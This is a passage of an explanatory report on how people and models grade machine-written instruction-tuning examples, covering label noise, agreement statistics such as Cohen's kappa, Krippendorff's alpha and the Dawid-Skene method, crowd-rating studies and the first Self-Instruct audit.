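# Human quality ratings of machine-written training examples: rating scales, grader agreement and noisy labels

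## What is graded, by whom and for what purpose

Companies and researchers now train language models partly on text that other language models wrote. Much of this text consists of examples that pair a request, such as "summarise this letter", with a response. Some of the examples are wrong, so people grade them for quality, or have a model do it, to find out how many are wrong or to remove them. The grades can also be wrong, so anyone who relies on them has to work out whether a low grade reflects a bad example or a grading mistake.

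### Instruction tuning and its examples

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict the next word in a vast body of ordinary text. The model can then continue a passage, but it doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with responses, is meant to close that gap. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) gave an early definition in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, and wanted models to follow instructions even for tasks absent from the training set. Writing a large dataset from scratch would have taken too much labour, so they recast 62 existing research datasets as instructions, with ten hand-written templates for each.

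A training example has an instruction that states the task, an input that supplies material to work on, and an output that the model should learn to give. For example, the instruction could be "Put these words in alphabetical order", the input "pear, apple, fig", and the output "apple, fig, pear". In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) write this relation as M(I, X) = Y, meaning that the model M should produce output Y when given instruction I and input X. The input can be empty, and the same task can be divided between instruction and input in different ways. "Write an essay about school safety" is an instruction that needs no input, but the same task can be given as the instruction "write an essay about the following topic" with the input "school safety".

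The output plays a special part in training. As Qin, Yang and colleagues set out in *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (2024), a survey of ways to select instruction data, software cuts each example into tokens (words or pieces of words), and training then minimises the quantity

L = −Σ log P(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the output only. Each term shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the next token of the output, given everything before it. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the output is correct. A wrong output therefore becomes a target to imitate. A muddled instruction does its harm less directly, by tying a response to a request that it does not answer.

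One reason to have models write training examples is that the work is hard for people. Wang and colleagues note that it takes creativity to think up new tasks and expertise to solve them. Human writers also tend to return to the same familiar tasks. Another reason is cost. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts the labour cost of one human preference example (a pair of responses with the better one marked) at about $1.30, and the cost of a machine-made one at between one and two cents. Preference examples differ somewhat from instruction examples, and the human figure is an estimate based on what one earlier project paid its crowd workers. But the human example costs 65 to 130 times as much, so the machine-made one would still be cheaper even if the estimate were well off.

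*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model wrote wholly or partly, has moved from a niche technique to a core component of training. It also warns that such data tends to lack diversity and to inherit errors and invented facts. The procedure in *FineInstructions* (2026) turns documents from the internet into billions of instruction-and-answer pairs, more than any team of people could read.

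### The data and the model trained on it

Graders can rate the training examples themselves or the responses a model gives after training on them. Wang and colleagues did both. One author of the paper checked 200 training examples, answering yes or no to whether the instruction describes a valid task, whether the input is appropriate, and whether the output is a correct and acceptable response. Graders rated the trained models' responses on a four-level scale from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or completely invalid).

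A researcher can also apply the A-to-D scale to training examples. The share of A grades then describes the teaching material, whereas the share among a model's responses describes what the model can do, which depends on both that material and what the model learned in pre-training. *Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) makes this distinction by calling differences between machine-made and human data themselves "first-order" effects, and differences in the outcomes of systems that contain the data "second-order" effects.

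Neither kind of grade can substitute for the other, because a model might learn the right format from examples whose answers are wrong, and might learn little from a flawless dataset whose examples are all alike. For this reason, Qin and colleagues treat quality, diversity and importance separately. They define importance as how much a given example matters to a given model's performance. They define a high-quality example as one with a clear, accurate and explicit instruction and a correct, coherent and relevant response.

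### Wrong examples and wrong grades

A data error is a fault in the training example itself, while a rating error is a grade that differs from the one the example deserves under the stated criteria. Suppose an example asks how many minutes there are in three hours. If its output is "150", the example contains a data error. If its output is "180" and a grader marks it wrong, the grader has made a rating error. Both errors occur if the grader marks "150" as correct.

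Any part of an example can contain errors. Das and colleagues sort these errors into instructions that nobody could follow, inputs that do not fit the instruction, outputs inconsistent with the instruction, and incorrect outputs. In one of their cases, the instruction is to describe a photo, but none is supplied. In another, the instruction is to list bordering countries, one per line, and the output is "(a)".

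Researchers often use the term label noise for all errors in a set of labels, here the quality grades, whether the errors are random or lean in one direction. Suppose an imaginary dataset has 1,000 examples, 100 of them faulty. A fairly careful grader catches 80 of the faulty examples and wrongly rejects 90 of the 900 good ones. The grader therefore reports that 17% of the dataset is faulty, when the true share is 10%, and more than half of the rejected examples are good. In general, if a share p of the examples is faulty, and the grader misses a fraction m of the faulty ones and wrongly rejects a fraction f of the good ones, the reported share is p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f. When faults are rare, the second term can easily be larger than the first.

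All this assumes that each example has a correct grade. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, caution that the true value may be unknown or contested, and that a single true value may not exist. They also note that people can often recognise a wrong label without knowing the right one. For example, someone who can't name the species of a tree in a photo can still tell that the label "strawberry" is wrong. Graders can reasonably disagree about whether a poem is moving, but not about the answer to most arithmetic questions.

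### Why graders disagree

When two people give the same example different grades, the simplest explanation is that somebody misread the guidelines, clicked the wrong button or got tired. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to catch such slips in a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators gave labels and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they judged all the labels and explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if the annotators who gave it no longer accepted any of the explanations for it. Such slips can raise or lower a grade, and averaging over several graders reduces their effect.

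Averaging does much less for systematic severity or leniency. A severe grader gives lower marks than others whatever the quality of the work. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, borrow a model of this from educational testing, the many-facet Rasch model:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − ρ − τₖ.

Here Pₖ is the probability that a grader gives grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ the probability of the grade just below. θ is the quality of the response, δ the strictness of the criterion (factual accuracy may be harder to satisfy than readability), ρ the severity of the grader and τₖ the height of the step up to grade k. If θ − δ − τₖ = 1, a grader with ρ = 0 who is choosing between "fair" and "good" picks "good" about 73% of the time, while a grader with ρ = 1 picks it half the time. If the severe grader happens to mark most of one model's responses,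 that model looks worse than it is. Severity can be separated from quality only if graders mark some of the same material or are linked through other graders who do. The steps τₖ can also differ from grader to grader, to account for centrality, the tendency to stay in the middle of the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply the same family of models to language models as graders.

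Unclear criteria produce another sort of disagreement, since careful graders fill the gaps in different ways. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "Berlin decided", where the guidelines have to specify whether Berlin is a place or an organisation. In quality grading, graders might disagree about a correct answer that runs to three paragraphs because the criteria don't mention length. Harvey and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the guidelines lack the necessary information, from impossibility, where the item lacks it. An example that refers to a missing table is a case of impossibility, at least if the criteria include accuracy. Better guidelines resolve ambiguity, but training graders can't supply information missing from the item.

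The remaining disagreements are real differences of judgement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues call this human label variation, where people choose different labels for valid reasons. It is not always easy to tell from error. In one example from Das and colleagues' collection, the question is whether keys could be lying on top of a car while their owners went swimming, and the output is "No". Das and colleagues class this as incorrect, because people might well leave their keys there in a place with little car theft. That reading seems right to me, but a grader who took "could happen" to mean "would sensible people do this" would pass the output without making a mistake. In such cases, adding graders gives a better picture of how opinion divides but may not bring agreement.

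### Forms of rating

The simplest rating is yes or no. It is quick, but a nearly perfect answer and a barely passable one get the same grade. An ordinal scale has several ordered grades, such as A to D or 1 to 7, but the steps between them need not be equal. The drop from B to C, for example, may be much larger than the drop from C to D. With a numerical rating, the distances between scores are assumed to be meaningful, so averages and differences make sense.

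Researchers often convert ordinal grades to numbers without much discussion. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescale 1-to-7 grades to a 0-to-1 range and train a model to predict them, which in effect treats every step as the same size. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, average the scores from 1 to 7, weighting each by the probability that a model grader assigns to it. If the grader puts 60% on 5 and 40% on 6, the result is 5.4, which is convenient for ranking but does not make the underlying scale any finer.

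A grader can rate one response on its own or choose between two. According to Bansal and colleagues, a single rating measures how good a response is, but it is hard to settle on for something like a poem about roses in the style of Shakespeare. They add that choosing between two poems is easier but does not show how far apart they are in quality. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) notes that the choice also does not record the reasons for the preference. Tripathi and colleagues point out that single ratings suffer when graders calibrate the scale differently, while pairwise choices can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. They also note that the number of pairs grows fast, from 10 for five responses to 190 for twenty.

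Pairwise comparison has a more basic limit for judging training data, because it can identify the better of two outputs without showing that both are bad. Most instruction datasets also contain only one output per instruction, so there may be nothing to compare it with.

### Uses and graders

Ratings have three main uses. The first is auditing, which means grading a sample to estimate how much of a dataset is sound. With 200 examples and a true share near one half, the margin of sampling error is about seven percentage points either way, and rating errors add to the uncertainty. The second is filtering, which means grading every example and keeping those that pass a threshold. Qin and colleagues also describe keeping a range of percentiles, which fixes how many examples remain however poor the dataset is. The third is comparing trained models, where graders judge several models' responses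 to the same instructions.

The effect of a rating error depends on how the ratings are used. An audit can still be accurate despite many individual mistakes if wrongful passes and wrongful rejections balance. Mistakes don't cancel out in filtering, because each one either keeps a bad example or discards a good one. A uniformly severe grader would badly distort an audit but need not affect a percentile filter or a ranking of models, because the order stays the same.

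Wang and colleagues asked the people who had written the test instructions to do the grading. They explain that ordinary crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small jobs, could not judge many of the tasks, such as writing a program or translating formal logic into plain language. Authors know exactly what they meant by the criteria, but they have a stake in the result. Outside experts have less of a stake but cost more. Crowd workers are cheaper and easier to find in large numbers, but Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish point out that they often lack the training and calibration of the professional raters who mark large educational tests.

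A model can grade an entire dataset at low cost, while a person would need more than 800 hours to grade 50,000 examples at one minute each. But a model is the wrong grader when the aim is to record what people prefer. Harvey and colleagues treat this as a separate problem of grader identity, in which a grade may look reasonable but come from the wrong kind of grader.

The usual way to check grades, whoever assigns them, is to have several graders mark the same items and measure how often they agree, commonly with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement. Harvey and colleagues object to treating agreement as proof of correctness, because graders who misread the criteria in the same way will agree and still be wrong. Comparing the grades with experts' reference grades is a more direct test, provided the experts' grades are sound and the items they marked resemble the rest.

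## How agreement between graders is measured: methods from 1960 to 2021

The simplest measure of agreement between two graders is percentage agreement, the share of responses to which they give the same grade. It depends on how many grades the scale has. Two people picking at random would agree half the time on a pass-or-fail scale, but only a quarter of the time on a scale from A to D. Percentage agreement also rises when one grade is very common. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a University of York teaching page on agreement, gives the example of an observer who always answers "no". If a colleague says "no" to 80 cases out of 100, this observer reaches 80% agreement without looking at any of them. Someone who passes every training example unread will likewise agree 80% of the time with a careful grader who passes 80% of them.

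### Cohen's kappa

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for chance, which Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, derive in a few lines. Let pₒ be the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement that chance alone would produce. The most that two graders could achieve beyond chance is 1 − pₑ, and what they did achieve is pₒ − pₑ. Kappa is the second quantity as a share of the first:

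κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

pₑ is the sum, over all grades, of the share of responses to which grader 1 gave that grade multiplied by the share to which grader 2 gave it. This is how often the two would agree if each kept to their own mix of grades but assigned them without regard to the responses. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below chance.

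In this invented example, two graders mark the same 100 responses from A to D. The rows show grader 1's grades and the columns show grader 2's.

| | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 14 | 5 | 25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Total | 30 | 22 | 24 | 24 | 100 |

The graders agree in the diagonal cells, which add up to 24 + 12 + 14 + 19 = 69%. Chance agreement is 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.22 × 0.22 + 0.25 × 0.24 + 0.23 × 0.24, or about 0.254. Kappa is therefore (0.69 − 0.254) / (1 − 0.254) = 0.58.

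With a sample of 100, that figure is quite uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.71, based on a standard error of 0.062 from the formula on the University of York page, √[pₒ(1 − pₒ) / (n(1 − pₑ)²)].

### Near misses and merged grades

Of the 31 disagreements in the table, 29 are between neighbouring grades, two are between A and C, and none is between A and D. Cohen's original formula makes no distinction among them. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, allowed for partial disagreement by attaching a penalty w to each pair of grades:

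κ_w = 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × share expected by chance),

where the sums run over all the cells of the table. With linear penalties, a gap of one, two or three grades costs 1, 2 or 3. With quadratic penalties it costs 1, 4 or 9. In the invented table the observed quadratic penalty is (29 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 100 = 0.37 per response, against 2.63 expected by chance, and κ_w is 1 − 0.37 / 2.63 = 0.86. Linear penalties give 0.74.

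Researchers can also merge grades. If A and B count as acceptable and C and D as unacceptable, 19 of the 31 disagreements disappear. The graders then agree on 88 responses, and kappa rises to 0.76 even though chance agreement doubles to 0.50.

The same grades gave 0.58, 0.76 and 0.86 because each coefficient measures something different. The 0.58 describes how well the graders agree on the exact grade, and the 0.76 how well they agree on which side of the line between B and C a response falls. The 0.86 reflects how far apart their grades tend to be, and it makes their agreement look better than it is because these graders almost never differ by more than one step. For someone who plans to keep the As and Bs and discard the rest, 0.76 is the relevant figure. For someone keeping only the As, it is the kappa for A against everything else, which is 0.71.

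Real grades show the same pattern. The University of York page gives an example in which health visitors and family doctors each rated the physical health of 366 patients as poor, fair, good or excellent. Kappa was 0.13 on the four grades and 0.31 after merging them into two. Weighted kappa was 0.23 with linear penalties and 0.35 with quadratic ones. Merging raises kappa here because graders who miss the right grade tend to choose one next to it. Merging unordered answers can lower kappa. When schoolchildren answered "yes", "no" or "don't know" to a question about coughing, once on paper and once in an interview, merging "no" with "don't know" lowered kappa slightly, from 0.41 to 0.39.

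Quadratic penalties assume that confusing A with C is four times as bad as confusing A with B, but an ordinal scale doesn't justify that ratio or any other. Cohen wanted a committee of experts to set the penalties in advance, but the York page's author suspects that most people use their software's defaults. Readers need to know the penalties to interpret a weighted kappa.

### More graders, missing grades and rank order

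Cohen's kappa compares only two graders. In 1971 the biostatistician Joseph Fleiss extended it to larger groups by counting the pairs of graders who agree. If three graders give a response the grades A, A and B, one of the three pairs agrees, so that response scores one third. Observed agreement is the average of these scores. Chance agreement is Σ pₖ², where pₖ is grade k's share of all the grades given. Because Fleiss' kappa pools the grades, different people can grade different responses, as long as each response receives the same number of grades.

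Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, removes that restriction too and copes with missing grades. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average distance between two grades of the same response, and Dₑ is the average distance between two grades drawn from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure distance. If all disagreements count equally, alpha for the invented table is 0.59, very close to kappa. If the distance is the squared number of steps, alpha is 0.86, like the quadratic kappa. Artstein and Poesio think alpha is better suited to many labelling tasks than plain kappa, but warn that the choice of distance makes its value harder to interpret.

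Rank correlation measures only whether graders put responses in the same order. If grader 1 gives A, B and C in equal numbers and grader 2 always marks one grade lower, their rank correlation is 1, although they never agree and kappa is −0.29. Rank correlation is therefore useful for rankings and percentile filters, but not for audits.

In *The Testing Effect and Far Transfer*, a study of learning, several scorers marked test answers right or wrong. Kappa was 0.82 in one group of students and 0.74 in another, while the correlations between two scorers' total marks were 0.97 and 0.93. The study compared groups, so consistent marking was enough. Part of the gap between kappa and the correlations must come from adding up answers, since a marking error on one answer can offset an error on another in the total.

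### Verbal labels

Papers often describe kappa values using the labels for agreement in Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977): "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing a single example.

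In that example, two neurologists sorted patients' records into four grades by how certain the diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. They agreed on only 43% of the 149 patients from Winnipeg. The Winnipeg neurologist called 84 of these cases certain, and the New Orleans neurologist only 44. The table's totals show this systematic difference, but a label like "fair" does not.

Other fields use different thresholds. According to Artstein and Poesio, researchers who code the content of texts have usually wanted at least 0.8, and have allowed tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.8. Krippendorff later described even 0.8 as "a pretty low standard". Agreement between the graders in the invented table is "moderate", "substantial" or "almost perfect" depending on which coefficient is used, and the confidence interval around the lowest of the three spans two labels.

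### When nearly everything passes

Suppose two graders each fail five of 100 responses, with no overlap. Both pass the other 90, so they agree on 90%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. This illustrates the prevalence effect, in which kappa can fall to zero or below when nearly all items receive the same grade, even though the graders mostly agree.

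Artstein and Poesio defend the result. Graders can agree most of the time by indiscriminately choosing a very common category, so the real test is whether they agree on the rare one. They show that when failures are rare, kappa is close to the share of one grader's failures that the other grader also failed. That share is zero in this example, so the two graders may not reliably find faulty examples, even though they agree 90% of the time.

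But a low kappa doesn't prove that graders are careless. The University of York page works out what happens when two graders are each right with probability q, whatever the true category, and make their errors independently. If a share p of the items is faulty,

κ = p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) / (1 − 2q)²].

Two graders who are each right 90% of the time have a kappa of 0.64 when half the items are faulty and 0.25 when one in twenty is. Kappas from datasets with different shares of faulty items are therefore not comparable, and a researcher who tests graders on a sample with extra faulty examples will get a higher kappa than the full dataset would give.

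*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives a kappa of −0.053 for two annotators who are each 90% accurate when one category covers 95% of the items. But the calculation uses 90% as the rate of agreement between the annotators, not the accuracy of each. Two annotators who are each 90% accurate and make independent errors would agree on 82% of the items, giving a kappa of 0.25, which is still a poor score for such accurate annotators.

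Kilem Gwet's coefficient AC1 estimates chance agreement differently. On a pass-or-fail scale, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of passes. For the two graders who share no failures, that is 0.095 instead of kappa's 0.905, and AC1 is 0.89. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, argue for AC1 using the scores that three evaluators gave to 57 clinical trials. AC1 avoids kappa's collapse, but 0.89 is oddly high for two graders who never failed the same example. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that AC1 values are not comparable with kappas, so Landis and Koch's labels do not apply to them. With data this lopsided, the full table of the graders' ratings is more informative than any coefficient.

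### Agreement and accuracy

None of these coefficients can reveal a mistake that all the graders share. Suppose two graders check 100 responses, 10 of which are faulty. Both graders catch the two faults that are garbled sentences but miss the eight that are wrong dates in fluent paragraphs. They agree on every response, so their kappa is 1, even though they missed 80% of the faults.

Graders sometimes agree on a wrong grade by chance. Passonneau and Carpenter calculate that two annotators who are each 80% accurate on a yes-or-no task will both be wrong on 4% of the items (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent. Errors usually aren't independent, because some items are hard for everyone. In Passonneau and Carpenter's own experience with labelling names in text, different annotators tended to miss the same difficult names.

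Agreement is still worth measuring, because graders who differ cannot all be right under the same criteria. Artstein and Poesio repeat Krippendorff's conditions that a meaningful test needs at least three graders, chosen by stated criteria, who work independently from written instructions fixed in advance. Graders who discuss difficult cases before marking them are not working independently. Long-standing collaborators of the researchers, in effect, aren't either, because they may agree through knowing what the researchers are looking for.

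High agreement doesn't guarantee useful training labels either. Artstein and Poesio describe simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from very inconsistent labels, as long as the disagreements followed no pattern. Models did worse when annotators mostly agreed but their remaining disagreements followed a pattern, because a model can learn a pattern of mistakes.

### Averaging several graders

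Averaging reduces random errors, and a formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910 predicts by how much. Treat each grade as a number made up of the response's true quality plus an error. Reliability r is then the share of the variation in grades that comes from true quality:

r = T / (T + E),

where T is the variance of true quality and E the variance of the error. Averaging k graders leaves T as it was and divides E by k, so the reliability of the average is T / (T + E/k), which rearranges to

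R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.5, the result is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75 for three graders, 0.83 for five and 0.90 for nine, so each extra grader adds less than the one before.

The formula assumes that grades behave like numbers with equal steps, that all graders judge the same quality with the same reliability, and that their errors are independent. It applies to reliabilities of the kind estimated by correlations, and there is no such justification for using it with an ordinary kappa. Independence is the most important assumption. Suppose the variance of true quality (T) and the error variance (E) both equal 1, but half of the error variance is shared, perhaps because confident prose misleads every grader. Two graders then correlate at 0.75, because shared error raises the correlation just as true quality does. The formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for the average of three graders, but true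 quality accounts for only 60% of the variance in that average. Even with an unlimited number of graders, that share would not exceed two thirds.

### Estimating each grader's errors

Averaging ratings gives every grader equal weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each grader's errors separately, even when nobody knows the right answers. Their setting was medicine, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently.

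Dawid and Skene's method estimates an error table for each grader, which later work on noisy quality scores calls a transition matrix. Each row corresponds to a true grade and lists the probabilities that the grader will assign each possible grade. Counting a grader's errors requires the true grades, but these are unknown, and working out the most probable ones requires the error tables. The method therefore starts with a guess and alternates between estimating the grades and estimating the tables.

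A common first guess comes from the graders' votes. If two of three graders fail an example, the method provisionally counts it as two thirds faulty and one third sound. It then adds up these fractions to fill in the error tables. Suppose the faulty fractions add up to 40 across all the examples one grader marked, and to 30 across the examples that grader failed. The grader's estimated rate of catching faults is then 30 out of 40, or 75%. The same fractions give an estimate of how common faults are overall.

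The method then keeps those tables fixed and recalculates the probability of each true grade k for every example, using Bayes' rule:

P(k | grades) ∝ πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …

Here πₖ is the overall share of grade k, and θ₁(k, y₁) is the probability that grader 1 gives the observed grade y₁ when the true grade is k. The method replaces the vote with the new probabilities, recalculates the error tables from them, and repeats the cycle until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call it a "slow but sure" way to find the most likely values. No round makes the observed grades less probable under the model, but the procedure can stop at an answer that is better than those close to it without being the best overall.

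Passonneau and Carpenter work through a case in which this overturns a majority. In terms of quality grading, suppose 20% of examples are faulty, and three graders have these habits:

| | Fails a faulty example | Fails a sound example |
|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 75% | 40% |
| Grader 2 | 65% | 30% |
| Grader 3 | 90% | 20% |

Graders 1 and 2 fail an example and grader 3 passes it. The weight for "faulty" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and the weight for "sound" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. Scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives a probability of about 11% that the example is faulty. Grader 3's pass outweighs the two fails because graders 1 and 2 often fail sound examples, while grader 3 rarely passes a faulty one.

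The error tables also handle graders who don't read the examples. If someone fails 10% of examples regardless of quality, that person's grade multiplies both weights by the same number, so it has no effect on the result. A consistently harsh grader remains useful, because the model estimates how strongly a fail from that grader indicates a bad example.

Passonneau and Carpenter tried the method on the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowd workers labeling each sentence. It gave most sentences a high-certainty label, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and cost less than half as much as using trained annotators. However, the model calculates that certainty from its own assumptions, so the certainty is only as reliable as those assumptions.

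Dawid and Skene's method assumes that graders err independently once the true grade is known. If they all overlook a wrong date, the method will give a high probability that the example is sound. It also ignores how hard each item is, a limitation raised in a UC San Diego talk on labelling images. Walter, who applied the approach to three radiologists' diagnoses, notes that error rates cannot be recovered from two fallible observers. Two graders using a pass-or-fail scale give a results table with three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the share of faulty examples and two error rates for each grader. A third grader brings both counts to seven. On a scale from A to D, each grader has twelve unknown error rates, so each must mark a good many examples.

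### Untrained and crowd graders in 2021

By 2021, researchers routinely paid crowd workers to rate machine-written text, and two studies that year examined the quality of those ratings. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, notes that 39% of the papers in an earlier review used one to five evaluators, but large crowds were becoming more common.

In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to judge whether a person or a machine had written a story, news article or recipe. For each type of text, the researchers collected 50 examples by people, 50 by OpenAI's GPT-2 and 50 by its much larger successor, GPT-3. Each participant rated five texts of one type, some by people and some by one of the models, on a four-point scale from "definitely human-written"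 to "definitely machine-generated".

When the researchers merged the four grades into two, participants were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Alpha for the GPT-3 texts was between 0.00 and 0.05. Even so, about half of the ratings used one of the "definitely" grades.

Participants had to identify the author of each text, and someone can fail at that but still judge quality well. If GPT-3's recipes were as good as people's, nobody could have told them apart, and an alpha near zero would be due to the texts rather than the readers. The participants' explanations are more worrying for quality grading. In a sample of 150, 47% of the reasons concerned form, such as spelling, grammar and style, and 25% concerned content. Different people cited the same feature for opposite conclusions. Readers who judge by form will miss wrong answers that are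 fluently written, and by 2021 models' most common failures were no longer in fluency.

Clark and colleagues then gave 1,170 new participants one of three short forms of training. Accuracy was 52% after written advice on what to look for, 55% after three practice texts with explained answers, and 53% after practice on pairs of human and machine texts. Only the three practice texts made a statistically significant difference to accuracy overall, and the difference was not significant for stories, news or recipes separately. They also doubled the share of participants' reasons that concerned content, to 50%, and raised the share of "definitely" ratings to around 65%, so confidence grew more than accuracy. Alpha was at most 0.11 after every form of training.

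In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) studied quality ratings directly. They first surveyed 45 papers that had used Mechanical Turk to evaluate stories, puns and similar text. More than half used a five-point scale, and three raters per item was the most common number, but 14 papers did not report the number of raters and 32 did not report the raters' qualifications.

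Karpinska and colleagues then ran a version of the usual design. Three workers rated each of 200 short stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to a prompt. One set of stories came from Reddit users and another from a version of GPT-2 trained on such stories. Three English teachers later rated both sets. The table gives average ratings, with a range where the researchers repeated the task on three days with different workers.

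| | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, one story at a time | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
| Crowd workers, both stories together | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

Crowd workers who saw one story at a time rated human and machine-written stories almost the same. On the day with the smallest gap, the human stories scored only 0.02 higher for relevance. The gap grew to 0.79 when workers saw both stories together, probably because they could compare them. Teachers produced a gap of 1.28 while seeing one story at a time. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, but most crowd workers rated only one or two. That is too few ratings per worker to estimate Dawid and Skene's error tables reliably.

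Many workers also cannot have read the stories properly. The platform recorded an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the median time between that worker's submissions was 13 seconds. When Karpinska and colleagues removed everyone with a median below 40 seconds, they lost about 42% of the ratings. Agreement on the human-written stories also fell from an alpha between 0.11 and 0.27 on the first day to one between −0.04 and 0.02 on the second, although the instructions and entry requirements were identical.

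The teachers' ratings show the prevalence effect. All three teachers gave the same grammar grade to 24.5% of the GPT-2 stories and the same relevance grade to 25.5%, yet alpha was 0.00 for grammar and 0.54 for relevance. Relevance varied widely, but nearly all the grammar was good, so the grammar grades bunched near the top of the scale and more of the agreement on them could be expected by chance.

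Two of the teachers later met to discuss the 60 stories on which they had disagreed most. When they rated the stories again before talking, one of them departed from their own earlier grade in about 20% of cases. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and they still differed on the rest because one teacher was stricter than the other. The teachers were few and came from the researchers' own contacts. They also rated all the human stories a week before the GPT-2 ones, so a change in their standards could have affected the comparison. Three more teachers, hired through a freelance website, reproduced the main result in the same order and agreed with one another better. The first group of teachers was not very expensive, at $187.50 for 200 stories compared with $144 for crowd workers.

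The first group of teachers agreed with one another on coherence about as little as the crowd did on the day its agreement was highest. The teachers' alpha was 0.14 for the human stories and 0.17 for GPT-2's, compared with 0.14 for the crowd. The teachers' average ratings could still separate the two sources, because each average came from 600 ratings and much of the random disagreement cancelled out. Judgments of single stories don't benefit from this averaging, and all three teachers gave the same coherence grade to only 13% of the GPT-2 stories.

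## The first audits of machine-written instructions, December 2022

In December 2022, two research groups released large sets of training examples that language models had written with very little human help. Each group checked 200 of its examples by hand and found that just over half were correct. Both groups trained models on the data, mistakes included, and the models became much better at following instructions. The researchers took this as a sign that faulty examples can still be useful, but their experiments only partly support that claim.

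### How GPT-3 wrote the Self-Instruct data

Wang and colleagues started with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, each with one worked example. To get more, they gave the original GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, a numbered list of eight instructions and let it continue the list. Six of the eight came from the human-written tasks and two from GPT-3's earlier output. They later trained the same model on the examples it had written, hence the name Self-Instruct.

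GPT-3 next wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction, following a prompt that contained complete examples of other tasks. It usually wrote the input first. With classification tasks, where the answer has to be one of a few labels, that order produced lopsided data. For a task about detecting grammatical errors, for instance, most of the inputs had no errors. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 name the labels first for classification tasks and then write an input to fit each one.

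The only quality control was a set of simple automatic filters. A new instruction had to score below 0.7 against every existing one on ROUGE-L, which measures how much two texts share the same words in the same order. The filters also removed exact duplicates, instructions that mentioned images, pictures or graphs, and examples that gave different outputs for the same input. The last rule caught some wrong answers, but no other step checked whether an output was correct. The final dataset had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, because some instructions came with several inputs. The outputs averaged only 19 words, and the whole dataset cost about $600 to generate.

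### One grader and 200 examples

For the audit, Wang and colleagues randomly picked 200 instructions and one example of each. The author who graded them judged that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, and 58% of the outputs were correct and acceptable. All three parts were valid in 54% of the examples.

If faults in the instruction, input and output were unrelated, only about 42% of the examples would be valid in all three parts (0.92 × 0.79 × 0.58). The actual share was 54%, which means that faults tended to occur together, as one would expect when a bad instruction or input leaves no correct answer. In one example, the instruction is to find the candidate with the highest salary, the input lists a few unexplained numbers for each person, and the output is "Highest salary". Checking only the outputs would therefore have caught 42 of every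 46 faulty examples.

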